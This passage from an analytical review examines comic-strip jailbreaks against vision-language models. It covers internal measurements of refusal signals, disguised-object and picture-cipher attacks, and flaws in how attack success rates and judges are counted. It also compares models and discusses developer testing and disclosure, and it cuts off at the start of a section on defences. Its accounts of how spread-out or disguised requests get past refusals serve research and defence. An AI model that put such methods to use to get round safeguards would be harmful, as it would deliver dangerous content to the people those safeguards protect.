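The logit lens shows which word the model would choose next if it stopped at an earlier layer. Normally the model converts its vector into word probabilities only after the last layer. The logit lens applies the same conversion after layer l:

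p = softmax(W·hₗ + b),

where W and b are the model's own output weights. The result is a provisional next word for each layer. These readings can mislead, because training never required the earlier layers to produce readable words.

### Disguised objects

Azulay and colleagues used both tools to study their object swap, which replaces a dangerous object in a scene with something like a banana. In Qwen3-VL-32B, late-layer activity along the refusal direction was strongest for openly harmful text, weaker for pictures of harmful objects, and much weaker still when the objects were disguised. Disguising harmful words in text also reduced this activity.

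Researchers applied the logit lens to a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, using 20 pictures of dangerous objects and edited versions with harmless substitutes. The prompt asked for one word describing the object. With the edited pictures, words like "banana" gained strength in the early and middle layers, but words like "bomb" remained strong in the later layers, which process meaning. The harmless words recovered only at the end. In readings taken across the picture, the harmless words appeared at the substitute object and the dangerous ones in its surroundings. The model was apparently inferring the missing object from its context, much as a comic reader infers a missing event.

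Azulay and colleagues suggest that the model may check for harm before it has finished processing what the scene implies. They call this explanation preliminary. The two measurements come from different models, and the one-word task contained no harmful request, so the measurements don't show the dangerous concept and a weak refusal signal in the same run.

The signal may also be weak for the simpler reason that the model often misunderstood the requests, which would make it less likely to refuse them. In the attack trials, Qwen3-VL-32B misunderstood 45% to 63% of attempts, depending on the type of replacement.

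### Missing the harm or failing to refuse

*Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) argues that a picture shifts a model's internal activity so that an unsafe request looks safe. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, argue instead that models recognise the harm but fail to refuse. They object that the evidence for the first view came from requests reworded to move the harmful part from the text into the picture. The rewording might have caused the failure to refuse, and a picture may not convey an abstract harm such as fraud.

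Researchers paired openly harmful text with a picture. In three open models, the last-token vectors formed separate groups for harmless requests, harmful requests that the model refused, and harmful requests that it answered. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, one main axis separated harmless from harmful requests, and another separated refusals from harmful answers. Many of the harmful answers also contained warnings about danger or illegality.

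The researchers then defined a jailbreak direction d, which points from the average refused request to the average answered one. They measured how far a picture moved each request along it:

s = (h with picture − h without picture) · d.

The shift was larger for requests that the model answered. When the researchers pushed refused requests along d, 68% to 80% of them became successful jailbreaks on LLaVA. Removing the shift lowered the success rate. These results are good evidence that the shift affects refusal in LLaVA, a 2023 model.

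The evidence that models recognize the harm is weaker. Harmful and harmless requests differ in subject and vocabulary, so a model can represent them differently without recognizing that either is harmful. Openly harmful text also provides a signal that a comic's typed prompt usually lacks. Wei, Li and colleagues found a similar shift when the harm was only in the image, but those images included typed keywords. A request spread across wordless panels is closer to the ambiguous inputs they tried to avoid, and the model may miss the harm in it.

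### Seeing the parts without connecting them

The closest internal evidence on spread requests comes from Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*. They built pairs of inputs in which the picture and the question are each harmless alone, but one of the two combinations is unsafe. In 60 pairs, only a small region of the picture changes, such as a traffic light that turns red while someone asks whether they can cross. In another 57, one word of the question changes.

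The three main models classified 78 unsafe pictures as safe. In 61 of those cases, the model correctly answered a separate question about the crucial detail, such as whether the light was red. It had detected the detail but did not use it in the safety verdict.

To find where the information was lost, the researchers copied vectors from the safe version of an input into the unsafe version, one layer at a time, and checked when the verdict changed. In pairs the models judged correctly, the information started in the changed region or word, passed to the text after it, and reached the last token 54% to 70% of the way through the layers.

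When the model missed a hazard, the signal in the relevant picture region was as strong as usual, but the model's representation of the text after the picture shifted only 9% to 20% as far towards "unsafe" as it did in correct cases. When the question asked only about the detail, it shifted 75% to 85% as far. Making this text attend more to the relevant parts of the picture recovered 32 of 59 missed hazards, which supports the explanation that the model registered the hazard but carried too little of that signal into the text.

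"Recognising the harm" can therefore mean recognising the separate elements or recognising what they mean together. A model may recognise candles, a hidden box and a dark room without concluding that they indicate a surprise party. A comic jailbreak succeeds only if the model connects the panels, so the traffic-light result can explain such a jailbreak only if a model can make that connection when answering but not when judging safety. The difference between the two kinds of question suggests that this is possible, but the study tested yes-or-no verdicts, not jailbreaks.

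### The effect of a blank image

Even a blank image can change how readily a model refuses. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) added a plain white picture to 1,319 harmless but risky-sounding requests and 655 harmful ones. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning both on and off, which made 22 settings. The picture clearly made models more ready to refuse in ten settings and less ready in seven.

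They then blocked every position after the image from reading the image's tokens. These are the refusal rates, in per cent:

| Model and requests | Text only | Blank image | Blank image, reading blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, harmful | 93.9 | 67.9 | 96.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Clean version), harmful | 61.1 | 29.2 | 55.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, harmless | 46 | 82 | 55 |

In MiMo and Qwen, the image came after the request. These models process tokens from left to right, so the image must have acted after they had encoded the request, close to the decision to refuse or answer. In Qwen, adding the image's average effect to the last-token vector of 100 harmless text-only requests raised refusals from 44 to 65. A random change of the same size did not raise them.

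The mere presence of an image could therefore explain part of a comic's success, but it can't explain all of it. A blank image made Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct stricter, yet Tan and colleagues' comics still reached an ensemble success rate of 93.5% on the same model.

Zhang, Feng and colleagues also say that their results disprove Li, Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that refusal depends primarily on the text. That conclusion is certainly too strong for models like MiMo. But Li and colleagues chose harmful requests that models consistently refused as text, and a small change in readiness to refuse matters less when the harm is obvious. Text can be the main influence on whether models refuse such requests, even if images have a large effect on whether they refuse other requests.

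### Refusal neurons for text and pictures

Li, Zhang and colleagues also looked for the individual neurons (single values inside the network) that cause refusal. They replaced each candidate with its average value on safe requests and checked whether refusal became less likely. Because other neurons can take over when one is disabled, they repeated the search twice after disabling those they had already found.

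For text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons in each of ten models, less than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate for similar harmful requests by 9 to 33 percentage points. For pictures, the same search found zero to nine neurons, and disabling those had no consistent effect on new pictures. When a harmful picture came with a neutral typed request, disabling the text neurons still lowered the refusal rate by about 20 points on average. Models seem to rely partly on their text safety mechanism even when the harm is in the picture.

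Models could still have a safety mechanism for pictures that involves many neurons with small effects. Li and colleagues estimate that text safety occupies about five directions and picture safety at least 50. The text estimate is uncertain, because removing five text directions from Qwen2.5-VL lowered refusal by only five points. In some models, disabling the text neurons mainly removed stock refusal phrases and had less effect on the decision to refuse.

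### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), a study of text models, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt proposed two general explanations for jailbreaks. The first, competing objectives, is that safety training conflicts with something else the model has learned to do, such as following instructions. An attacker can exploit this conflict by, for example, telling the model not to apologise. The second, mismatched generalisation, is that the model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training did not cover. For example, a model might learn to read an unusual code from its general training data but learn to refuse harmful requests only when they are in ordinary language.

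The neuron results fit mismatched generalisation, because the text mechanism has no equally compact counterpart for pictures. Azulay and colleagues' findings also fit, if the model understood the disguised objects while its refusal signal was weak. The missed traffic lights fit too, since the models could use the detail to answer one kind of question but not to judge safety. Harmful answers that contain warnings fit competing objectives better, because the model seems to have detected a problem and continued anyway.

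Neither explanation fully accounts for the effect of a blank image. The image gives the model no competing task, and mismatched generalisation could explain unreliable refusal but doesn't predict which models will become stricter.

Tan and colleagues looked for signs of conflict in the written reasoning of one Qwen model. When a text-only jailbreak included rules against refusing, the reasoning often went back and forth between the safety guidance and those rules, sometimes in a loop, which is consistent with competing objectives. But the model appears to be Qwen3.5 9B, on which that jailbreak almost never worked, so the conflict rarely led to a harmful answer.

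With comics, harmful content sometimes appeared in the model's reasoning before any mention of the harm. The model then tried to remove that content from its final answer. A safety check of only the final answer would miss the earlier material. The late mention of harm could result from poor safety training on comics, the instruction to complete the story, or both.

A few hand-picked records can't show how often any of this happens. Written reasoning also doesn't fully reveal the computation behind an answer. A model might detect the harm internally before writing about it.

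### What this means for commercial models

Outside researchers can't make these measurements on most commercial models because they don't have the weights. Azulay and colleagues could count how often GPT-5.2 or Claude Haiku 4.5 answered a disguised request, but they couldn't measure refusal activity inside either model. When a commercial service refuses a comic, the refusal may come from the model or from a separate filter, and when it answers, researchers can't tell from the text alone whether the model missed the harm.

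Results from open models are a poor substitute for tests on commercial models, because open models differ from one another. Zhang, Feng and colleagues checked in five models whether the blank image had shifted a known refusal signal before the answer began. It had in three, but in the other two refusal changed without a matching change in the signal. Commercial models may also be much larger and have different safety training. Their developers have the weights and could run the same tests.

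## How far the success rates can be trusted

Outside researchers can't look inside commercial models, so most evidence about how those models handle comics comes from counting harmful answers. The count depends heavily on how many tries each request gets and on what the judge labels harmful.

### One try or five

An attack that succeeds on 30% of tries has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries (1 − 0.7⁵), so an attack that usually fails can have a high reported success rate if one success in five tries is enough to count.

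Zhang and colleagues' average for comics, also about 83%, uses the best of up to five scores. They don't give the rate for a single try, so readers can't tell how much repetition raised the average. Their term "evaluation attempts" probably means new answers but could mean new scores for the same answer.

In practice, repeated tries are rarely independent. Azulay and colleagues published rates for both one try and five, which makes it possible to check. The last column shows what five independent tries would have produced, in per cent:

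| Attack and model | One try | Five tries | Five tries if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture cipher, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.1 | 40.9 | 55.9 |
| Picture cipher, GPT-5.2 | 3.8 | 8.2 | 17.6 |
| Word swap in pictures, Qwen3-VL-235B | 30.6 | 51.5 | 83.9 |
| FigStep, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33.0 | 45.9 | 86.5 |
| FigStep, Gemini 3 Flash | 10.1 | 10.1 | 41.3 |

The real rates are lower because some requests are much harder than others. If request i succeeds with probability pᵢ on each try, the expected rate over K tries is the average of

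1 − (1 − pᵢ)ᴷ

over all the requests. Suppose half the requests never succeed and the other half succeed 60% of the time. The one-try rate is still 30%, but the five-try rate is only 49%, because repetition does nothing for the first half. The word swap on Qwen3-VL-235B looks much like this.

A five-try success rate can't be converted into a one-try rate without knowing how the chance of success varies between requests. In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues tested 100 harmful prompts while varying how randomly the model chose its words. The average one-try rate hardly changed except at the highest settings, but the chances for individual prompts changed a great deal. The researchers say that comparing rates with different definitions is like comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one.

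The number of tries can change which attack looks stronger. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the MM-SafetyBench pictures had a 7.6% success rate with either one try or five, while FigStep's rate rose from 4.0% with one try to 10.1% with five.

Repetition also raises the success rate of plain requests. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an old open model, without any jailbreak. A language model judging the answers counted no successes when each request got one answer, but counted half of the requests as successful when each got 100. A comparison between comics and typed requests is therefore fair only if both get the same number of tries. Zhang and colleagues seem to have used the same rule for every method, which makes the gap between their methods more trustworthy than the 83% figure.

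### Any version of the comic

The ensemble success rate in ComicJailbreak also counts a goal as achieved if any of several tries succeeds, but each try uses a different kind of comic. When Tan and colleagues tested GPT-5, the most successful kind of comic worked for 19% of goals, while the ensemble rate was 31.5%.

The ensemble rate is closer to the risk from a determined person who will try every version, while the single rate is closer to the risk from someone who sends one comic. On Gemma 3 12B, comics succeeded far more often than reworded goals without a story under the same ensemble rule, so the rule doesn't explain their advantage.

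A harmless goal counts as refused if the model refuses even one version of it, which makes models look more cautious than they are with any single comic. The rule for harmful goals similarly makes them look more vulnerable. Tan and colleagues' refusal detector also searches the first sentence for set phrases, including "Hello!" and "illegal", so it would record a response that opens with "Hello!" as a refusal.

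### Where the pass mark is

The pass mark was 4 out of 5 in the VRSA trial and 5 in the first comic trial. Zhao and colleagues publish VRSA's average scores, which roughly indicate how much this difference matters.

On GPT-4o, 61% of VRSA's answers scored at least 4, and the average score was 3.81. If all the failed answers scored 3, about 20% of answers must have scored 5. If the failed answers scored lower, more of the successful ones must have scored 5, up to all 61%. By Zhang and colleagues' pass mark of 5, VRSA's success rate on GPT-4o could therefore be anywhere from 20% to 61%. Allowing five tries would raise it further, so the published figures aren't enough to determine whether VRSA or the first comic attack works better on that model.

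### The averages in the first comic trial

Some of the averages that Zhang and colleagues report are wrong. Their paper gives a success rate for each of the eleven models, so anyone can recalculate them:

| Method and questions | Average in the table | Average in the text | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comics, MM-SafetyBench | 90.97% | 83.39% | 83.39% |
| FigStep-Pro, MM-SafetyBench | 46.94% | 40.47% | 43.26% |
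| Comics, HADES | 83.72% | 83.58% | 83.72% |
| FigStep-Pro, HADES | 36.06% | 34.58% | 36.06% |

The printed averages for the HADES questions are correct. For the MM-SafetyBench questions, all six printed averages are about 9% too high in relative terms. This would happen if someone added an average to the column's eleven figures and still divided by eleven. Adding 83.39 to the comic results and dividing by eleven gives exactly 90.97, and adding 40.47 to the FigStep-Pro results gives exactly 46.94. A spreadsheet error is the most likely explanation, although it doesn't explain where the 40.47 came from.

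The paper also claims a 46% improvement over FigStep-Pro, the best earlier method. This figure is in percentage points, since it is the average of two differences given in the text, 42.92 and 49.00. The recalculated differences are 40.1 and 47.7 points, which average 43.9. The relative improvement is much larger than 46%, since the comics succeeded about twice as often as FigStep-Pro. None of these errors changes the ranking of the methods.

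The average depends more on which models were tested than on how it was calculated. On the MM-SafetyBench questions, comics had an average success rate of 73% on the six commercial models and 96% on the five open ones. Testing additional open models would have raised the overall average with the same attack.

### How often the judges are wrong

The choice of judge can matter more than any of this. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted 144 successes out of 150, or 96%. A language model judge, which also scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted four, or 2.7%. The researchers read 50 of the answers, all from one model, and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Because these contained no refusal, the first judge counted them as jailbreaks.

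More elaborate judges also make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them with human labels. In one test set of 330 answers where GPT-4o mini had not refused, people considered only 73 (22%) to be successful jailbreaks. The best judge agreed with people on 95.2% of the answers. The judge from JailbreakBench agreed on 85.5%, which works out at about 30 false alarms and 18 misses.

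Because these errors partly cancel out, that judge would still have reported a fairly accurate success rate of 26%. But the errors won't reliably cancel out, because their balance can differ between attacks. They also stop cancelling out when a study takes the best of several answers, because a single false alarm is then enough to record a success, while a judge that misses one harmful answer may still catch another.

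Mu and Nguyen and colleagues studied text jailbreaks. The best evidence for comics comes from Tan and colleagues, who had eight trained annotators label 2,869 answers. Two annotators labelled each answer, and a third settled any disagreement.

People can agree by luck, especially if most answers are harmless, so the researchers report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

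Here pₒ is how often the annotators agreed, and pₑ is how often they would have agreed by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators' kappa was 0.751, which researchers usually consider substantial. For example, if they would have agreed on 60% of the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.751 means they agreed on about 90%.

The study's main results come from a majority vote of three judge models. In the next table, the false positive rate is the share of answers that people found harmless but the judge flagged. The false negative rate is the share that people found harmful but the judge missed.

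| Judge | False positives, harmful prompts | False negatives, harmful prompts | False positives, harmless prompts | False negatives, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 8.9% | 16.5% | 43.7% | 33.3% |
| StrongREJECT | 13.0% | 24.6% | 31.1% | 33.3% |
| BeaverDam-7B | 10.8% | 18.9% | 8.9% | 51.1% |
| Majority vote | 10.0% | 18.3% | 23.4% | 42.2% |

The judges did much worse on harmless prompts about sensitive topics. People found 45 of the 1,435 answers harmful, while the judges flagged 352 by majority vote. The judges missed 42.2% of the harmful answers, so they caught about 26, which means only about 7% of their flags were right.

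Some false alarms came from sensitive vocabulary, such as a mention of an "adult-oriented platform" in otherwise harmless advice. The judges also missed a cheerful post that promoted a dangerous internet challenge. This part of the audit used only ten prompts, so one or two unusual ones could have changed the rates considerably.

It would be a mistake to conclude that 93% of reported comic jailbreaks are false. The success rates come from harmful goals, where the judges did better and harmful answers are far more common. We can estimate the effect of the judges' errors there. If t is the true success rate, the measured rate should be

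0.817t + 0.10(1 − t),

because the judges catch 81.7% of harmful answers and wrongly flag 10% of the others. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best single kind of comic had a measured rate of 75%, which would correspond to a true rate of about 91%. The 14.5% for typed requests would correspond to about 6%. Correcting for the errors therefore makes the gap between comics and typed requests larger.

This correction is rough because the error rates are averages over all the models and attack types. They also appear to include refusals, which are easy to recognise as harmless. Comics get fewer refusals than typed requests, so the judges' false-alarm rate on comics may be higher than 10%.

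Low ensemble rates need the most caution. If each harmless answer had an independent 10% chance of being wrongly flagged by the judges, a model that never gave a harmful answer would still have an ensemble rate of 34% with four comics per goal, about the average. GPT-5 mini's ensemble rate was only 18.5%, so the judges must wrongly flag fewer of its answers, presumably because many are plain refusals. Judge error could still account for some of that 18.5%, but it could much less easily explain a rate of 90%.

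Azulay and colleagues also used three judges, which were unanimous in 84.3% of 3,975 evaluations. Only 24 disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. The judges were consistent with one another, but they could share the same mistakes, so agreement with people would be better evidence of accuracy. Two of the three, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the models under attack, so they sometimes graded their own answers.

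### Whether a harmful answer is any help

A high success rate doesn't show that the answers help anyone do harm, even if the judges score harmfulness perfectly. In an example from Azulay and colleagues, GPT-5.2 decoded a request for tools that collect email addresses from websites and listed well-known programming tools. All three judges scored this as full compliance. The model did comply, but a web search would have produced much the same list.

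Researchers can study how useful jailbroken answers are by checking whether they are correct. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to refuse harmless questions with easily graded answers, in subjects such as maths and biology. They then used eight jailbreaks to get past the refusals. On maths questions, every jailbreak worked, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

Newer models lose much less ability than that result suggests, so their jailbroken answers may still be useful. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal score, while the more capable Claude Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when it could think for as long as possible. Losses tended to be larger on questions that needed more reasoning. Zhu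 and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, conclude that developers shouldn't count on jailbreaks making a strong model much less capable.

All of these questions were text. With a comic, the model also has to read the pictures, so some loss of accuracy is plausible. The studies of comic attacks haven't measured this loss. Their judges look for answers that are specific and on topic, and some rubrics also mention correctness, but a language model judging the answers can easily give high marks to detailed instructions that wouldn't work.

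A correct answer may also add nothing to what is already public. The comic studies don't compare their answers with search results or published guides, and neither do Zhu and colleagues or Nikolić and colleagues. Researchers could test this directly by giving two groups the same task and a search engine, giving only one group the jailbroken answers as well, and having experts grade the results without knowing which group produced them. For dangerous subjects, they would need a safe substitute task.

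Comparing the output with public information doesn't work for some of the goals in ComicJailbreak, such as a sexist article or a speech encouraging people to gamble away their savings, because the text itself is the harm. The person who asks for it learns nothing new but saves effort, which matters most to someone who wants hundreds of versions. The quality of the text also varies. GPT-5 mini's gambling speech came with a "reality check", which would make it less useful as propaganda, though Tan and colleagues still present it as a successful jailbreak.

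## Differences between models and what developers report

Both comic studies found large differences between models, and OpenAI's GPT-5 models did best in each.

### Results for each model

In Zhang and colleagues' trial, each comic spreads the request over several panels. These are the success rates for typed questions and comics, in per cent:

| Model | Typed, MM-SafetyBench | Comic, MM-SafetyBench | Typed, HADES | Comic, HADES |
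|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.9 | 47.3 | 0.0 | 22.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.1 | 50.3 | 0.0 | 57.1 |
| GPT-4o | 2.6 | 78.5 | 0.7 | 84.7 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 16.5 | 83.2 | 3.9 | 87.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.9 | 83.8 | 5.9 | 84.0 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 34.6 | 91.3 | 30.9 | 94.9 |
| Llama 4 | 11.6 | 95.6 | 4.8 | 97.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | 6.6 | 95.6 | 0.9 | 99.7 |
| GPT-4V | 6.9 | 95.6 | 4.0 | 94.8 |
| Gemma 3 | 7.7 | 97.8 | 1.7 | 99.2 |
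| DeepSeek-VL2 | 70.5 | 98.3 | 83.2 | 99.2 |

A model's response to typed questions is a poor predictor of its response to comics. Qwen3-VL gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the typed HADES questions but to nearly all of the comics. GPT-5 clearly leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet only on the HADES questions. On the other set, the two are three percentage points apart, or about 25 of 806 questions.

The comics succeeded much more often on Claude 4 Sonnet than on the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that a more capable model isn't necessarily safer unless its safety training keeps up. But typed questions and all four older image attacks also succeeded more often on Claude 4 Sonnet, on both sets of questions, so the newer model was probably less strict in general. It may also have been better at following the comics, but the trial didn't measure this.

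GPT-5's improvement over GPT-4o was less uniform. On the MM-SafetyBench questions, GPT-5 did slightly worse against typed requests and FigStep, which uses a single image of text. It did much better against the two attacks that use several images. FigStep-Pro's success rate fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, and the comic attack's fell from 78.5% to 47.3%.

Tan and colleagues put the whole request in one panel and also found that OpenAI's models resisted best. The next table shows seven of their 20 models. Both columns use the ensemble rule, which counts a comic as successful if any version of it succeeds and as refused if any version is refused.

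| Model | Harmful goals that succeeded | Harmless goals refused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 18.5% | 25% |
| GPT-5 | 31.5% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 90.5% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.0% | 11% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 95.0% | 16% |

The 14 open models ranged from 77.5% (Llama 4 Scout) to 95% (Kimi K2.5). Tan and colleagues didn't test any Claude models.

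Among the three OpenAI models, the ones that gave fewer harmful answers also refused more harmless comics. General caution could therefore explain the differences between them, but it can't explain the gap between OpenAI's models and the rest. GPT-5.1 refused fewer harmless goals than Gemini 2.5 Flash, yet comic attacks succeeded against it less than half as often. Kimi K2.5 refused about as many harmless goals as GPT-5 and was the most vulnerable model in the study.

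OpenAI's models therefore seem better at distinguishing harmful comics from harmless ones. Their advantage may be smaller than it looks, because the study's refusal detector would miss a polite refusal that contained none of the phrases it searches for.

Resistance to other jailbreaks doesn't explain the gap either. The text-only jailbreak that assigns a role and forbids refusal succeeded on 7.5% of harmful goals with GPT-5 and 2.5% with Qwen3.5 397B, but comics succeeded on 78% with the same Qwen model.

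### Possible explanations

Zhang and colleagues attribute GPT-5's resistance to "output-centric safety training". Traditional refusal training teaches a model to decide whether a request is acceptable. Output-centric training instead rewards the model for giving a safe answer, however the request looks. This should in principle help against comic-style attacks, because they disguise the request but not the answer.

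It is a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on comics. A proper test would compare two versions of the same model that differ only in their safety training. Results for GPT-5.2 provide some indirect support. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), the company took largely the same safety approach with GPT-5.2 as with GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. In Azulay and colleagues' trial, none of the four new picture attacks succeeded on more than 14.4% of requests with GPT-5.2, while the picture cipher succeeded on 97.5% with Gemini 3 Flash. But GPT-5.2 differs from Gemini in many other ways, and Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted two of the four attacks better than GPT-5.2 did.

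Extra filters are another possible cause. But Azure's moderation layer can't be the main reason comics had a low success rate against GPT-5 in Zhang and colleagues' trial, because they succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-4V through the same service. GPT-5 also did well in Tan and colleagues' study, which used the developers' own interfaces or OpenRouter, which gives access to many companies' models.

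Services' own filters evidently still stopped some answers, since Tan and colleagues say they excluded responses that these filters blocked from their audit of the judges. Their success rates don't separate these blocks from refusals by the model.

Model size is easier to examine, because the study includes smaller and larger models from the same families. Tan and colleagues write that larger models tend to be more vulnerable. Their ensemble success rates, in per cent, support this for only half of the pairs:

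| Smaller and larger model | Smaller | Larger |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 | 18.5 | 31.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B and 27B | 89.0 | 93.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | 77.5 | 86.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B and 72B | 90.0 | 86.5 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B and 235B, instruct | 93.5 | 86.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B and 235B, thinking | 92.0 | 91.5 |
| Qwen3.5 9B and 397B | 86.0 | 78.0 |

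The larger model was less vulnerable in all four Qwen pairs, though one pair differed by only one goal out of 200. Models in the same family can also differ in training, so even a consistent pattern wouldn't prove that size was responsible.

The two Qwen3-VL pairs also give a rough test of the effect of written reasoning, because the "thinking" versions, unlike the "instruct" versions, reason in text before they answer. The thinking version was slightly less vulnerable at the smaller size (92% against 93.5%) but more vulnerable at the larger size (91.5% against 86%). Reasoning therefore didn't make these models reliably safer, though both thinking versions refused more harmless goals than their counterparts, by five and ten percentage points. Reasoning is also a poor explanation for GPT-5's advantage, because Gemini 2.5 Pro reasons before it answers too.

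### What OpenAI tests in its newer models

Both comic studies predate GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. For newer models, one source is the developers' system cards, which describe a model's safety tests and are usually published with the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that uses forbidden requests combining text and pictures. The score is the share of answers that a grader classifies as safe. GPT-6 Astra generally scored higher than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored lower in the hate category, but the difference was not statistically significant.

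The card's section on vision doesn't mention comics, requests spread over several images, or images sent over several turns of a conversation. The test also uses only forbidden requests, so a model that refused every picture would get a perfect score. OpenAI measures unnecessary refusals elsewhere in the card and reports that Astra improved on both safety and helpfulness, but it doesn't give a separate result for harmless requests with images.

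OpenAI first used these image tests for ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out tasks. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* dates from July 2025, three months before Zhang and colleagues published the first comic trial. The tests may be too easy to show differences between recent models. Wizwand's *Multimodal Safety Evaluation on ChatGPT image input safety evaluations*, a page that collects benchmark results, lists scores between 94.6% and 99.5% for GPT-4o in six categories of harm. The reasoning version of GPT-5 scored between 96.8% and 100%, but GPT-4o scored higher in two of the categories.

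Those figures are second-hand, but they suggest that the two models were almost equally safe with images. With Zhang and colleagues' comics, GPT-4o and GPT-5 differed by 31 percentage points on one set of questions and 62 on the other. A near-perfect score on the older image tests is therefore weak evidence that a model can resist comics.

The GPT-6 Astra card has a separate section on jailbreaks, which doesn't mention images. One test uses a fixed set of prompts about biology, violence and cybersecurity that attacker models wrote to break earlier GPT models. Astra refused most of them. OpenAI acknowledges that using prompts written against the earlier models biases the comparison in Astra's favor. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, so training against the same attacker can't fully explain Astra's result.

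Another test uses attackers that adapt to the model's answers over several turns. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in all n attempts, so its score is one minus the attack success rate, where an attack succeeds if at least one of n attempts does. Astra improved on earlier models here too. In both tests, OpenAI switched off the classifiers and other safeguards that surround the model in its products, so the results describe the model alone, unlike Zhang and colleagues' results from Azure.

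The closest equivalent to a spread request is outside both sections, in OpenAI's tests of conversations about self-harm and violence. Typically, no single message in these conversations reveals the user's intent, but the whole conversation can. Astra made significant gains on these tests, which check whether a model can connect pieces of evidence that seem harmless separately. A model needs to do the same with a comic, but OpenAI doesn't describe any of these conversations as containing pictures.

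OpenAI puts vision and jailbreaks in separate sections in its later documents, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. A comic jailbreak belongs in both categories, so a developer that tests ordinary image requests and typed jailbreaks separately could easily miss it. Other developers design their own tests, so we can't infer their choices from OpenAI's.

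### Why newer models could differ

A newer model isn't always harder to jailbreak. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that OpenAI saw both GPT-6.2 models become less resistant to jailbreaks, then adjusted when they refuse high-risk requests. He describes the problem as partly mitigated.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an outside evaluation of several versions of the model with different safeguards, shows how much the surrounding filters can affect refusals. On one set of dangerous biology requests, an early version without the additional classifiers rarely refused, while every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that also refused every request in that test.

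These tests did not use images, but a researcher testing comics on the finished product could likewise mistake the filters' refusals for the model's own. SecureBio could tell them apart because OpenAI gave it access to versions with some safeguards removed.

Newer models are also better at reading pictures. Song (2026) reports for the Korean news site Wikitree that OpenAI's own image-understanding score rose from 47.4% for GPT-6 to 71.7% for GPT-6.2. The article also describes a trial by the technology site TechRadar, in which GPT-6.2 interpreted jokes and family photos in more detail but was little better at working out where a photo was taken.

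If a model gets better at reading comics, comic attacks could become more effective, but the model could also become better at recognising what the user wants. The older comic results are not enough to determine which effect is stronger.

### Use outside research and disclosure to developers

The comics in both studies came from the researchers themselves. Neither paper describes anyone else using a comic to get harmful material from a model. A high success rate in a trial also doesn't show how often people try this in practice. Developers can find this out more easily because they can examine what users send. OpenAI builds some of its safety tests from difficult conversations in real use, but its description of them doesn't mention picture sequences. OpenAI also warns that error rates on these deliberately hard cases don't represent ordinary traffic.

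Security researchers who find a flaw often tell the developer privately and allow time for a fix before they publish. Azulay and colleagues say they informed the affected companies before publication. The "Responsible Disclosure" section of Zhang and colleagues' paper describes open publication as the way to inform developers and doesn't mention any earlier notice.

Tan and colleagues also describe their work as responsible disclosure. They removed practical details from the riskiest categories, such as self-harm and weapons, and let only researchers access the harmful answers. These steps limit what readers can misuse, but the description of them also doesn't mention contacting developers. Either team may have done so without reporting it.

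OpenAI checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, so advance notice would have let it add comics to those checks before the method became public. Notice is less useful for open models, which made up 14 of the 20 models in one study and 5 of the 11 in the other. Their developers can release safer versions but can't update or withdraw copies that people have already downloaded.

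## Defences and their cost to harmless requests

An operator can screen a comic before the model sees it, add warnings to the prompt, check the model's answer, or use a model with different safety training. Any of these can lower the attack success rate simply by causing more refusals. A fair test therefore also needs harmless requests, preferably on the same topics as the harmful ones, but several of the main trials include none.

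### Screening the comic

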